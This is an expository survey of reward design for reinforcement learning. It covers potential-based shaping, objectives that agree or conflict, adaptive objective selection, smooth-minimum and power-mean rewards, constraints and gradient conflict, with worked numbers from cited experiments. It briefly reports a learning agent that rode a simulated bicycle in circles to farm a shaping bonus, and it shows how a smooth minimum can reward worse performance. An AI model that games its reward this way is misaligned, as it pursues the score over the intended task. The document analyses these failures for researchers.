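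Because training time is limited, a poorly chosen potential can still keep a program from learning a good policy. On Müller and Kudenko's grid, the wrong constant meant no useful policy after 250,000 steps. Liao and colleagues report a more drastic case on the lunar lander. With the potentials at their usual strength and the action penalty reduced to almost nothing, the score stayed near −400 for the whole run. They attribute this to the missing penalty, but plain SAC had no added penalty either and scored 268, so the potentials must have contributed to the failure, even though they leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem also guarantees less when several programs learn together. A potential then preserves the set of possible equilibria, but Mannion and colleagues note that a bad one can lead the group to a worse equilibrium than it would otherwise have reached.

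The value guess in Gupta and colleagues' method carries a different risk. If an overly cautious expert sets β very high, the guess rules out little and learning slows, especially in corridors with only one or two routes to the goal. If the expert sets β too low, the cap can fall below the true value of a state on the best route. The program may then abandon that route permanently, because the guarantee depends on the cap never being too low.

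A bonus that is not based on a potential can change the task. Mannion and colleagues describe a case reported by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a reward to help it learn. The program learned to ride in circles because this earned more of the added reward than reaching the goal did. Longer training would not have helped, because circling was the better policy under that reward.

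## When does adding objectives that do not conflict help?

In some tasks, a policy that is close to the best on one objective is close to the best on all of them, so the designer doesn't face the usual trade-off, such as giving up comfort to use less energy. For example, an engineer can score traffic lights by average delay per car or by throughput, the number of cars that pass, and better timing generally improves both. Either score could define the task, so adding the second is worthwhile only if it helps the program find a good policy sooner or get closer to the best one.

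### Agreement within a tolerance

Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, gave a formal definition of such tasks. The designer sets a tolerance ε_o for each objective o, the largest difference in that objective that doesn't matter. Write u_o(π) for the score of policy π on objective o. The set S\* then contains every policy within tolerance of the best on at least one objective:

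$$S^*=\{\pi:\ u_o(\pi)+\varepsilon_o\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}u_o(\pi')\ \text{ for at least one } o\}$$

The objectives do not conflict if no objective varies across that set by more than its tolerance:

$$\max_{\pi\in S^*}u_o(\pi)-\min_{\pi\in S^*}u_o(\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon_o\quad\text{for every } o$$

Brys and colleagues call these objectives "correlated", although the definition doesn't mention correlation. Suppose that only three traffic-light policies exist:

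| Policy | Average delay | Cars per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0 s | 103 |
| B | 38.4 s | 104 |
| C | 45.0 s | 96 |

With tolerances of 1 second and 2 cars, S\* contains A and B. They differ by 0.4 seconds and 1 car, so the objectives do not conflict, and the operator should take whichever policy training finds first. If the operator cares about differences in delay as small as 0.3 seconds, the objectives conflict and the operator has to choose between A and B.

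A looser tolerance can also create a conflict. If the operator accepts a loss of 10 cars per minute, C counts as a near-best policy on throughput, but its delay is 7 seconds longer than A's. A program that trained only on throughput could stop at C.

The definition covers only near-optimal policies. *Reinforcement Learning on Multiple Correlated Signals* (Brys and Nowé, 2014) describes work on a version that would cover all policies. This limit matters during training because two objectives can share their best policy and still rank mediocre policies in opposite orders.

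A newer measure looks at what policies do instead of how they score. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, consider a program that must serve many different weightings of the objectives. They assume that mixtures of K basic policies cover the best policy for every weighting. For each time step, they compare how often each basic policy reaches each state and takes each action with the average over all K. The *conflict coefficient* Γ is the largest difference, measured as a χ² divergence. It is 0 if one policy is best for every weighting, and it can rise to K − 1 if the basic policies have no states and actions in common. Under further assumptions about exploration and the program's value estimates, the regret after T attempts of H steps is at most of the order

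$$H\sqrt{C\,(1+\Gamma)\,T\,L}$$

where C measures how hard the task is to explore and L is a logarithmic term. Two basic policies with nothing in common give Γ = 1, which raises the bound by a factor of √2, or 41%.

When the objectives agree (Γ = 0), the bound is close to the one for a single objective. Agreement therefore removes the slowdown from having several objectives, but this analysis does not show that two agreeing objectives are faster to learn from than one. Any speed-up has to come from information that the second objective provides earlier than the first, or in states where the first provides little.

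### Turning one task into several objectives

Few tasks have two natural objectives that agree as well as delay and throughput do, but an expert can create such objectives through *multi-objectivization*, which Knowles, Watson and Corne introduced in evolutionary computation in 2001. In the version that Brys and colleagues use, the expert copies the reward several times and adds a different potential function to each copy. Potential-based hints do not change the best policy, so all the copies share it and the Pareto front is a single point. The copies help because the potentials differ, and each can point the program in the right direction in a different part of the task.

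Brockhoff and Zitzler's *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* gives a stricter definition of conflict for evolutionary search, which improves candidate solutions through random changes and selection. One solution weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective. Two sets of objectives conflict if they produce different dominance relations among the solutions. Suppose three solutions score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two objectives. None dominates another, and adding a third objective cannot change that, so a search that uses only dominance would run exactly as before.

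Only an addition that conflicts in this sense can speed up or slow down such a search. Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, proved this for a puzzle on strings of n zeros and ones. The goal is the string of all ones. Strings of ones followed by zeros, such as 11000, form a path to it, but they all have the same score. Every other string scores higher the more zeros it has, which draws the search toward the end of the path farthest from the goal. Once on the path, the search wanders at random and needs on the order of n³ tries to reach the goal.

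Adding the number of ones as a second objective makes each step along the path an improvement, so the search needs at most on the order of n² log n tries. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is about 46,000 tries instead of 1,000,000. Adding the number of zeros instead leads the search backward along the path, and with high probability the search then takes time exponential in n to find the all-ones string. Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues later found the same pattern in experiments on problems that already had more than one objective.

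Brockhoff and colleagues also combined the puzzle with its mirror image, whose best string is all zeros. Solving either puzzle alone takes on the order of n³ tries, but searching on both together finds both answers in at most the order of n² log n tries. On the path where the first score is flat, the second depends on the number of ones and so guides the search. On the other path, the second score is flat and the first guides the search. The two best solutions are opposites, but this does no harm because the search keeps a population that can hold both. A controller can follow only one policy at a time, so it depends far more on the objectives sharing an optimum.

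Splitting an existing objective into parts has a narrower effect than adding a new one. According to *Multiobjectivization by Decomposition of Scalar Cost Functions*, splitting can only create plateaus of solutions that the search cannot rank. These plateaus can help a simple search escape a local optimum, but they can also remove a slope it needed to reach better solutions.

These results do not carry over directly to potential-based hints. The shaped copies of a reward rank all policies identically, so they do not conflict in Brockhoff and Zitzler's sense. A search that compared only the returns of complete policies would gain nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can gain because it also learns from single steps, where the copies differ.

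### Acting on the most confident estimate

The simplest way to use several agreeing objectives is to add them up. Brys and colleagues proposed an alternative called *adaptive objective selection*, which uses one objective at a time:

1. After each action, the program updates a separate value estimate Q(s, a, o) for every objective o. All the estimates learn from the same experience.
2. In the next state, the program tests how clearly each objective's estimates separate the available actions.
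3. It selects the objective with the clearest separation.
4. It chooses an action using only that objective's estimates, usually the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one.

The test requires more than one number per action, because a large difference between two estimates may be noise. The program could store recent samples or track the variance, but both take extra memory. Brys and colleagues avoided this by using *tile coding*, a standard way of handling continuous states that lays several overlapping grids over the state space and stores a weight in each cell. The value estimate for a state is the sum of the weights in the cells that contain it, one from each grid. The program can treat those weights as a small sample and compare two actions with a paired t-test, which checks whether the differences between matched numbers are consistent.

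Suppose there are four grids and two actions. Under the delay objective, the first action's weights exceed the second's by 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Under the throughput objective, the differences are 10, −6, 8 and −4. The average difference is larger for throughput (2 against 0.5), but its sign varies across the grids. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for delay and 0.66 for throughput, so the program chooses the action based on delay. Multiplying every throughput weight by 100 would leave the throughput p-value unchanged, so the expert doesn't have to put the objectives on a common scale.

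The test measures consistency, not accuracy. The weights all come from one stream of experience, so the grids can agree on a wrong answer. This matters less in the long run. If the algorithm learns the true values for every objective, and the objectives are shaped copies of one reward, they all recommend the same best policy, so it no longer matters which one the agent uses.

### Traffic lights

Brys and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated grid of four junctions. A separate learning program controlled each junction. It observed only the times since its last two light changes and the relative lengths of that junction's queues at red and green. Every two seconds it chose whether to change the lights. The results cover 100 runs of 30,000 simulated seconds each. The cumulative columns add up performance over the whole run, so they also reflect learning speed.

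| Training signal | Final delay (s) | Final throughput | Cumulative delay | Cumulative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 38.91 | 1.72 | 21,747 | 851 |
| Throughput | 55.32 | 1.46 | 32,617 | 703 |
| Weighted sum | 38.84 | 1.72 | 21,154 | 859 |
| Adaptive selection | 38.56 | 1.73 | 20,927 | 862 |

The final delays for every method except the throughput reward are within half a second of each other, and their error ranges overlap. The benefit is clearer in cumulative delay, which was 3.8% lower with adaptive selection than with the delay reward alone. A weighted sum lowered it by 2.7%, but Brys and colleagues had to tune the weights (0.04 for delay and 0.96 for throughput), which adaptive selection doesn't require.

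The program trained on throughput did badly on throughput too, scoring 1.46 against 1.72 for the program trained on delay. It had learned more slowly rather than trading longer delays for higher throughput, and its results varied widely between runs.

Even so, in a run that Brys and colleagues examined after learning had settled, adaptive selection chose the throughput estimates more than 70% of the time. It chose them most often when the queue at green was longer. When the queues were equal or the one at red was longer, it relied more on delay, which builds up quickly among waiting cars. A signal that trains a poor controller alone can therefore be useful in particular states once another signal has helped produce good experience.

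### Two predators and a prey

In the second test, Brys and colleagues turned a single task into several objectives. Two predators chase a prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The prey moves at random 20% of the time and otherwise flees. The predators receive a reward of 1 when either catches the prey and 0 at every other step, so the reward is sparse. Brys and colleagues wrote three potentials. *Proximity* favours being close to the prey, *angle* favours having the predators on opposite sides of it, and *separation* favours distance between the predators.

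The experiments used each hint both in its raw units and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows steps per capture at the end of training and total steps over 1,000 episodes, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Training signal | Final steps, scaled | Final steps, unscaled | Total steps, scaled | Total steps, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 117 | 117 | 212,000 | 212,000 |
| Proximity | 90 | 452 | 131,000 | 480,000 |
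| Angle | 110 | 111 | 210,000 | 243,000 |
| Separation | 102 | 1,257 | 252,000 | 1,369,000 |
| Weighted sum of hints | 94 | 103 | 152,000 | 203,000 |
| Adaptive selection | 88 | 88 | 126,000 | 134,000 |

With scaled hints, adaptive selection was only slightly better than proximity alone, taking 4% fewer steps in total and 88 steps instead of 90 at the end. An expert who already knew that proximity was the best hint would have gained little from the other two. Adding all three with equal weights was worse than using proximity alone, and tuning the weights at best matched it. Separation slowed learning at first but led to a better final policy than no hint, so it would have looked harmful if the experiment had stopped early.

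Adaptive selection did better than the fixed weighted sum, which applies the same mixture everywhere, because it could use different hints in different states. It selected proximity most often when a predator was far from the prey, separation at middle distances, and angle close to the prey, especially when both predators were on the same side. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) that hints pulling in opposite directions can also cancel in a sum, leaving the program with no guidance.

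### How a harmless hint can ruin a training run

The unscaled proximity hint is still a potential, so it did not change the best policy. But after 1,000 episodes with this hint, the predators needed 452 steps to catch the prey, almost four times as many as with no hint.

The raw potential is minus the distance to the prey, and the discount factor in this experiment was 0.9. A predator that moves from 20 squares away to 21 therefore receives a hint of

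$$0.9\times(-21)-(-20)=+1.1$$

The wrong move earns more than the reward of 1 for catching the prey. Moving closer earns even more (+2.9), but a program that has tried only the wrong move has not yet received that reward. It therefore rates the wrong move above the untried ones and tends to repeat it.

Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting estimates leads to the same conclusion. The hint acts like a starting estimate of −20 for every action at that distance, when the true values lie between 0 and 1. In his 2003 note, Wiewiora warned that starting estimates that are too low can make the time to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a task without chance events, high starting estimates keep that time polynomial, because the program moves on to untried actions whenever one turns out worse than estimated.

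Brys and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the hint, which outweighed the original reward. But besides dividing the potential by 40, their scaled version of proximity adds a constant that makes every value positive. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such constants can determine whether a program learns at all, so the fall from 452 steps to 90 is probably not due to scale alone.

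The separation hint isolates the effect of scale, because its potential was positive in both versions. Müller and Kudenko derive a limit that explains why the raw version failed. The final state must have a potential of zero, so reaching the goal from state s gives a reward of 1 − Φ(s). If the predators are 20 squares apart when one of them catches the prey, their first success gives 1 − 20 = −19. To avoid this in a task with a reward of 1 for the goal and 0 otherwise, and with initial estimates of zero, the potential must stay between 0 and 1. All three scaled hints stay within that range. The raw angle hint, which goes up to π, exceeds it only slightly, and it increased total steps by only 15%.

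Experience corrects such errors slowly. Suppose a simple learner has a discount factor of 0.9 and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. If the estimates in a whole region start at 20 when their true value is near zero, each update lowers an estimate by only about 1%, because the neighbouring estimates it depends on are also too high. Every estimate in the region then needs about 300 updates to fall below 1. The predators' program sped this up by spreading its updates over several states at once, but 1,000 episodes can still be too few to correct the errors.

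Giving the hints similar sizes isn't enough if they are all too large relative to the original reward. For the unscaled sum, Brys and colleagues weighted the hints to have equal ranges. By their formula, each range is about 2.7, well above the reward of 1 for a capture. The sum reached 103 steps, much better than raw proximity or separation but worse than the 94 steps with scaled hints.

### Hints that help at different times

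A hint can help early in training and hurt later. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) showed this on Mountain Car, where a car must back away from its goal to gain speed. One hint rewarded progress to the right, toward the goal, and another rewarded height. The program learned a separate policy for each hint from the same random driving.

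In the first fifth of training, the policy with the rightward hint needed 379 steps on average, the one with the height hint 594, and the one with no hint 785. In the last fifth, the policy with the rightward hint still needed 290 steps, while the one with the height hint needed 182 and the one with no hint 185. A policy that combined the two hinted policies by vote needed 331 steps early and 180 late. Each hinted policy ranked the three actions and gave them 2, 1 and 0 points. Like the t-test, ranks do not depend on the scale of the estimates.

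The driving was random, so the hints could not have guided exploration. They helped only by spreading information through the value estimates faster.

Harutyunyan and colleagues added a third hint that rewarded speed, and it worked better than the other two throughout training. An agent using only this hint took 182 steps early in training and 150 late, compared with 215 and 162 for an agent using a vote of all three. Including the weaker hints therefore gave slightly worse results than using the best one alone, but finding the best one in advance would have required extra training runs.

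The same approach can remove the need to tune the size of a hint. In *Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble* (2015), Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues gave each of the three hints five scales, from 1 to 10,000, and let all the resulting policies vote. On Mountain Car, this vote's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a vote of policies with carefully tuned scales. The drawback is extra computation, since the program maintains 16 sets of estimates, including one with no hint.

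A more recent method with a regret guarantee, *ORSO* (2024), divides training time among candidate hints and judges each by how well the policy trained with it performs on the original reward. Unlike a consistency test, this guards against hints that only look informative. However, *ORSO* compares whole policies rather than choosing a separate hint for each state, as adaptive selection does.

### Two controllers for one robot arm

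Objectives that partly conflict can also work better together if their rewards overlap. In *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning*, Dag, Angleraud and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They used one controller for reaching, another for avoiding, and a rule that switched to the second whenever the obstacle came too close.

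In Sangiovanni and colleagues' original design, the avoiding controller's reward contained only a penalty for coming near the obstacle. Dag and colleagues added the two terms from the reaching controller's reward, a penalty for distance from the target and a bonus for reaching it. They report that the pair of controllers worked better with the shared terms, but give no figures for that comparison. The finding is plausible because a reward based only on the obstacle does not favor escapes toward the target over escapes away from it, and the reaching controller then has to make up any added distance.

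Their published figures compare the improved pair of controllers with a single controller trained on the sum of all the terms. In ten trials on each of five obstacle paths, the physical robot reached the target in 58% of trials with the pair and 24% with the single controller. It collided in 36% and 56% of trials, respectively. These results support using two controllers, but they don't show how much the shared terms contributed. Training the pair took 1,700 episodes, compared with 1,200 for the single controller, although the operator could then change the switching distance without retraining.

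### When to add another objective

Adding an objective is most likely to help if it shares its best policies with the original, is informative in states where the original is not, and has a suitable scale. Potential-based hints meet the first condition by construction. For any other objective, an expert needs evidence that the best policies are shared, and agreement early in training may not last. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a main score for each task and extra rewards, such as one for short answers. On maths, code and instruction-following, the extra rewards at first mostly repeated the main score. On writing, the share of the extra signal that contradicted the main score grew to more than half during training.

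An expert can check the condition about different states more easily, by finding the states in which each signal changes from one step to the next. Two hints that measure distance to the goal add little to each other, but a distance hint and an angle hint cover different parts of a chase.

The relative sizes of the reward terms matter even when every term looks sensible. When Dag and colleagues doubled the single controller's penalty for nearing the obstacle from 4 to 8 and kept the bonus for success at 4, its success rate fell from 87.4% to 23.1% and its collision rate rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. Automatic rescaling can also introduce errors. Leng and colleagues examine a common method that rescales each reward within a group of eight answers. If all eight are correct and one scores 0.01 lower on length, that answer receives −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 that a wrong answer receives in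 a group with four correct and four wrong answers.

Adaptive selection has a similar weakness, because it favours small, consistent differences over large, uncertain ones. This is usually harmless when the objectives share their best policies, since each eventually leads to the same behaviour. But if the objectives conflict, a small, reliable energy saving could override a large but uncertain collision risk.

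## How should objectives that conflict be combined?

When objectives conflict, no policy is best on all of them, so the expert has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The rule that combines the objectives into a reward fixes this trade-off before training starts. Some common rules cannot produce certain compromises, whatever weights the expert chooses.

### What weighted sums cannot select

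*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a good compromise. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

Suppose there are only three policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on two objectives. Policy A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. An operator who needs some of both objectives would choose B.

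If A scores (1, 0) on two objectives, B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1), no weighted sum selects B. With weights w and 1 − w, A's total is w, C's is 1 − w and B's is always 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always beats B, and changing the weights only switches the winner between A and C. If B scored (0.6, 0.6), it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Weights can select B only if it lies above the straight line from A to C on a graph of the two scores.

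This is why weighted sums found only two of the ten best policies in the original version of Mannion and colleagues' treasure game. In newer experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a weighted-sum learner tried 11 weightings and still missed solutions where the front curves inward. It also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of one total, missed only one solution in one test.

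If the controller tosses a coin before each run to choose between A and C, its average score is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. This is because mixing policies fills in the dents in the set of achievable average returns. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the set is then convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

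That result is weaker than it sounds. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 0.5, so the program does not favor the even mixture. Each run of that mixture also scores either (1, 0) or (0, 1), never (0.5, 0.5).

Whether lopsided runs matter depends on what the operator cares about. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to apply a *utility function* u, which turns the returns **G** on all objectives into one measure of satisfaction:

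$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

The left-hand version averages the returns over runs and then applies u, while the right-hand version applies u to each run and then averages the results. If u is the lower of the two scores, the mixture of A and C gets 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, while B gets 0.4 on both. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the left-hand version when only the average over many runs matters and the right-hand version when each run matters. For example, a company that heats a thousand homes might accept the mixture even though a family in one of the freezing homes would not.

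### The smooth minimum

An expert who wants balance could reward only the worst component. But then improving any other component earns nothing, which gives the program little to learn from. The *smooth minimum* gives the worst component most of the weight and leaves some for the rest:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta r_i}}$$

When β is negative, the factor e^{βr} is larger for a lower component. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* to train controllers for the magnets that hold hot plasma in a fusion device. They also gave each component a fixed weight. To make the components comparable, they first converted each error into a score between 0 and 1, using a "good" and a "bad" reference value. With β near zero, the formula gives an ordinary average, and with β below about −5, its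 result is close to the lowest component score. They ruled out positive values of β, which would favour whatever the controller already does well.

With β = −5 and two components, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Components | Mean | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Raising the worse component by 0.1 adds 0.11 to the reward, twice as much as it adds to the mean. Raising the better component by 0.1 *lowers* the reward. The derivative shows when this happens:

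$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i}=p_i\,\big[\,1+\beta\,(r_i-R)\,\big],\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

Here p_i is the component's share of the weight. It is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which turns negative when

$$r_i > R+\frac{1}{|\beta|}$$

With β = −5, improving any component that is more than 0.2 above the combined reward lowers the combined reward, because the component's weight shrinks by enough to outweigh the gain.

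The program can even increase its reward by doing worse on its better component. With the worse component fixed at 0.3, the reward peaks at 0.36 when the better one is about 0.56, so a controller at 0.9 and 0.3 gains 0.03 by letting the 0.9 fall to that level. Improving the worse component would gain 0.11, so the problem matters mainly when that component is hard to improve. For scores between 0 and 1, a β between −1 and 0 removes the problem, but the rule is then not much stricter than an average. With β = −1, components of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.51, compared with an average of 0.6.

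A different formula avoids the penalty altogether. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, combine scores between 0 and 1 with a *power mean*:

$$\mu_p(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the minimum as p falls further. Improving a component never lowers the combined value. With p = −1, components of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.45. Raising the lower component by 0.1 increases this to 0.55, while raising the higher one by 0.1 increases it only to 0.46.

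The power mean also puts a lower bound on each component. If n components combine to y, none can be below (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^{1/p}. For two components, p = −2 and a combined score of 0.9, the bound is 0.83. (The paper's text gives 0.38, which does not follow from its formula.) An ordinary mean of 0.9 guarantees only 0.8, and the difference grows at lower scores. An ordinary mean of 0.5 allows one component to be zero, whereas the power mean with p = −2 is zero whenever any component is.

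### Combining at each step or over the whole run

A weighted sum gives the same result whether the expert combines the components at each step or combines their returns at the end, but with a minimum or smooth minimum, these two methods can rank policies in opposite orders.

One policy might alternate between steps scoring (1, 0) and steps scoring (0, 1), while another scores (0.4, 0.4) at every step. The smooth minimum with β = −5 is about 0.007 at each step for the alternating policy, far below the steady policy's 0.4. But the alternating policy averages (0.5, 0.5) over a whole run, and the smooth minimum of those averages is 0.5, which is higher than the steady policy's 0.4.

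Tracey and colleagues apply their rule at each step, which suits a plasma that must always keep the right shape and current. This approach would suit the heated room less well. A heat pump that runs hard when electricity is cheap and idles when it is expensive may do badly on one component at almost every step, even though its totals for the day are good.

El Mabsout and colleagues combine long-run values instead. Their program estimates a separate discounted return for each component, multiplies it by 1 − γ to scale it back to between 0 and 1, and then applies the power mean. The agent can therefore sacrifice one objective for a while if doing so leads to better results later.

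They also let the expert set priorities by raising the baseline of less urgent components. An offset of δ replaces a score f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ). In their lunar lander, fuel economy has an offset of 0.5, so it counts as 0.33 even when its score is zero. Getting near the landing pad has no offset, so a poor score there lowers the total much more, and the program works on it first.

This program learned quickly, as measured by the tasks' original rewards. It reached the target score on the lunar lander in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ, the fastest standard algorithm in the comparison, and 128,000 for DDPG, the algorithm it extends. On a one-legged hopping robot, it needed 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ and 154,400 for DDPG. After 48,000 steps on the hopper, the program scored 2,289 with the combination rule, a power mean, and 750 without it. Without the rule,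 many robots stood still and collected about 1,000 for staying upright. The power mean gave almost no reward for standing still because the speed components were near zero. However, El Mabsout and colleagues report that their program reaches a lower final level of performance after long training.

Applying a non-linear rule to whole returns causes other difficulties. Most learning algorithms rely on the return being a sum, so that the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The lower of two total returns can't be split this way. Vamplew and colleagues describe a remedy in which the state includes the rewards received so far. They also warn that potential-based hints may no longer leave the best policy unchanged if the expert adds them to the rewards and then applies a non-linear utility. It may be safer to treat the hint as a separate objective.

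Estimates become biased too. Suppose the program has to estimate the lower of the two *average* scores for the coin-tossing mixture, which is 0.5. The lower score in any single run is 0, so averaging the lower scores from many runs still gives 0. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem for concave utilities, a class that includes the minimum and can express a preference for fairness or low risk. Earlier methods needed far more experience than training on an ordinary reward. The paper gives the first guarantee for policy-gradient methods that matches the rate for an ordinary reward, at which halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

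### Limits, priorities and tests

Instead of weighting an objective, an expert can set a limit on it. If A, B and C are the only options, maximising the first score while requiring at least 0.4 on the second selects B, which no choice of weights could do.

The standard formal version, a *constrained Markov decision process*, limits expected values, so a policy that chooses at random can meet a limit on average but violate it in many runs. Following A in 60% of runs and C in 40% gives an average of (0.6, 0.4). This satisfies the limit and beats B on the first objective, but 60% of runs score zero on the second. A limit on an average is fine for a monthly energy budget. But constraints that a system should "never or rarely" violate, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list as a separate obstacle from multi-objective rewards, need a check at every step, like the override that kept indoor CO₂ below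 1,000 parts per million.

A stricter method, *lexicographic* ordering, compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, a policy with a 1.00% risk of an accident and no reward beats one with a 1.01% risk and a reward of 1,000. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with a small map. In one state the best policy gives up a high reward for a safer route, and in another, where both routes are equally risky, it takes the more rewarding one.

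Exact ties on the first objective are rare when a program estimates risks from experience, so the second objective may never affect its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that lets the program give up a limited amount of each objective to improve the next. This helps, but the expert again has to choose a number, in this case the size of that limit.

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace weights with tests. The expert writes pass-fail tests, such as "the torso stays above 1.2 metres", and indicative tests, which measure how well a run did on one objective. The program compares two runs as follows:

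1. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, they are equal.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass equally many, the program goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and prefers the run that passes the first test on which they differ.
4. If they still tie, it compares the indicative measures, starting with the one that training has improved least.

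A neural network learns a return that agrees with these comparisons, a second network divides the return into rewards for single steps, and SAC trains on those rewards. Yu and colleagues compared the method with SAC trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. In the task below, a simulated two-legged robot has to run upright:

| Measure | Target | Hand-written reward | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
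| Uprightness | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 |

Both robots missed the speed target by about the same margin. The robot trained on the hand-written reward also ran too low, although that reward weights height three times as heavily as uprightness. It was more upright than it needed to be. The tests gave no extra credit for the excess uprightness, so training could concentrate on the targets still unmet.

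The expert chooses thresholds instead of weights, but the thresholds still set the trade-off. In a separate test with the speed target at 8, tightening the uprightness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the robot's speed from 7.34 to 5.55. Early learning was slower than with the hand-written reward because the program had to learn the reward as well as the policy. Since all runs that pass every test are treated as equal, training does not reward further improvement, even if the robot could run faster without doing worse on the other objectives.

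### Penalising violations or withholding the objective

Engineers who keep to an ordinary reward have two common ways of including constraints. They can subtract a penalty for each violation, or they can withhold all credit for the main objective until the policy meets every constraint. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, compared the two on the problem of setting a power grid's generators to minimise cost while keeping voltages and line loads within limits. With J for the cost and P for the total penalty, the rewards are

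$$R_{\text{sum}}=-J-P\qquad\qquad R_{\text{replace}}=\begin{cases}-J+k & \text{if all constraints hold}\\ -P & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wolgast and Nieße call the first *Summation* and the second *Replacement*. The constant k is meant to raise the reward of valid solutions above that of invalid ones. They estimated it from 1,000 random trials, using either the worst or the average cost. Only the worst-cost version comes close to giving validity strict priority over cost. For example, if costs run from 0 to 100 and k is the average, 50, a valid solution that costs 90 earns −40, while an invalid one with a penalty of 10 earns −10.

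In the first of two test problems, voltage control with five generators, random settings that cost less also tended to violate constraints less (a correlation of +0.78). In the second, dividing production among 42 generators, cheaper settings tended to violate them more (−0.42). Wolgast and Nieße trained ten controllers with DDPG on each reward. They then measured the share of invalid solutions on unseen grid data and, for the valid ones, how far the cost was from a conventional solver's optimum.

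In voltage control, Summation with a large penalty did better than Replacement with the average-cost constant on both measures. Reducing violations also reduced costs, so withholding the cost signal only removed useful information. In the 42-generator problem, the same two rewards had similarly low rates of invalid solutions (0.126% for Summation and 0.097% for Replacement), but controllers trained with Replacement came much closer to the optimal cost and varied less between runs.

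Replacement with the worst-cost constant gave the fewest violations overall but also the worst costs. It was also unstable. On the larger problem, two of the ten controllers ended with 26% and 69% invalid solutions. A large jump in reward at the edge of the valid region may be hard for the program to learn.

Wolgast and Nieße recommend trying both rewards, starting with Summation, and favouring Replacement when the objective conflicts with the constraints. Two problems are weak evidence for that rule, especially since the second also had eight times as many settings to control. The correlations also came from random settings, and objectives can be correlated across random policies but conflict among the best ones. Still, measuring the correlation takes only a thousand random trials, and in this study it indicated the better reward for both problems.

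### When the gradients conflict

The rules so far define what the program should aim for, but conflict between objectives also affects how it learns. A neural-network policy has many adjustable parameters, and the *gradient* of an objective is the direction in which changing them improves that objective fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°, or equivalently, when their inner product is negative. A small step along one then makes the other objective worse. Training on a weighted sum adds the gradients, so their conflicting parts cancel unnoticed.

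Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, change this step in PPO. Their version, GCR-PPO, keeps a separate value estimate and a separate gradient for each reward component. The expert labels each component as a *task* term, such as forward speed, or a *regulariser*, such as a penalty on joint torque. If the gradient g_R of a regulariser conflicts with the gradient g_T of a task term, the program removes the conflicting part:

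$$g_R\leftarrow g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T\rVert^2}\,g_T$$

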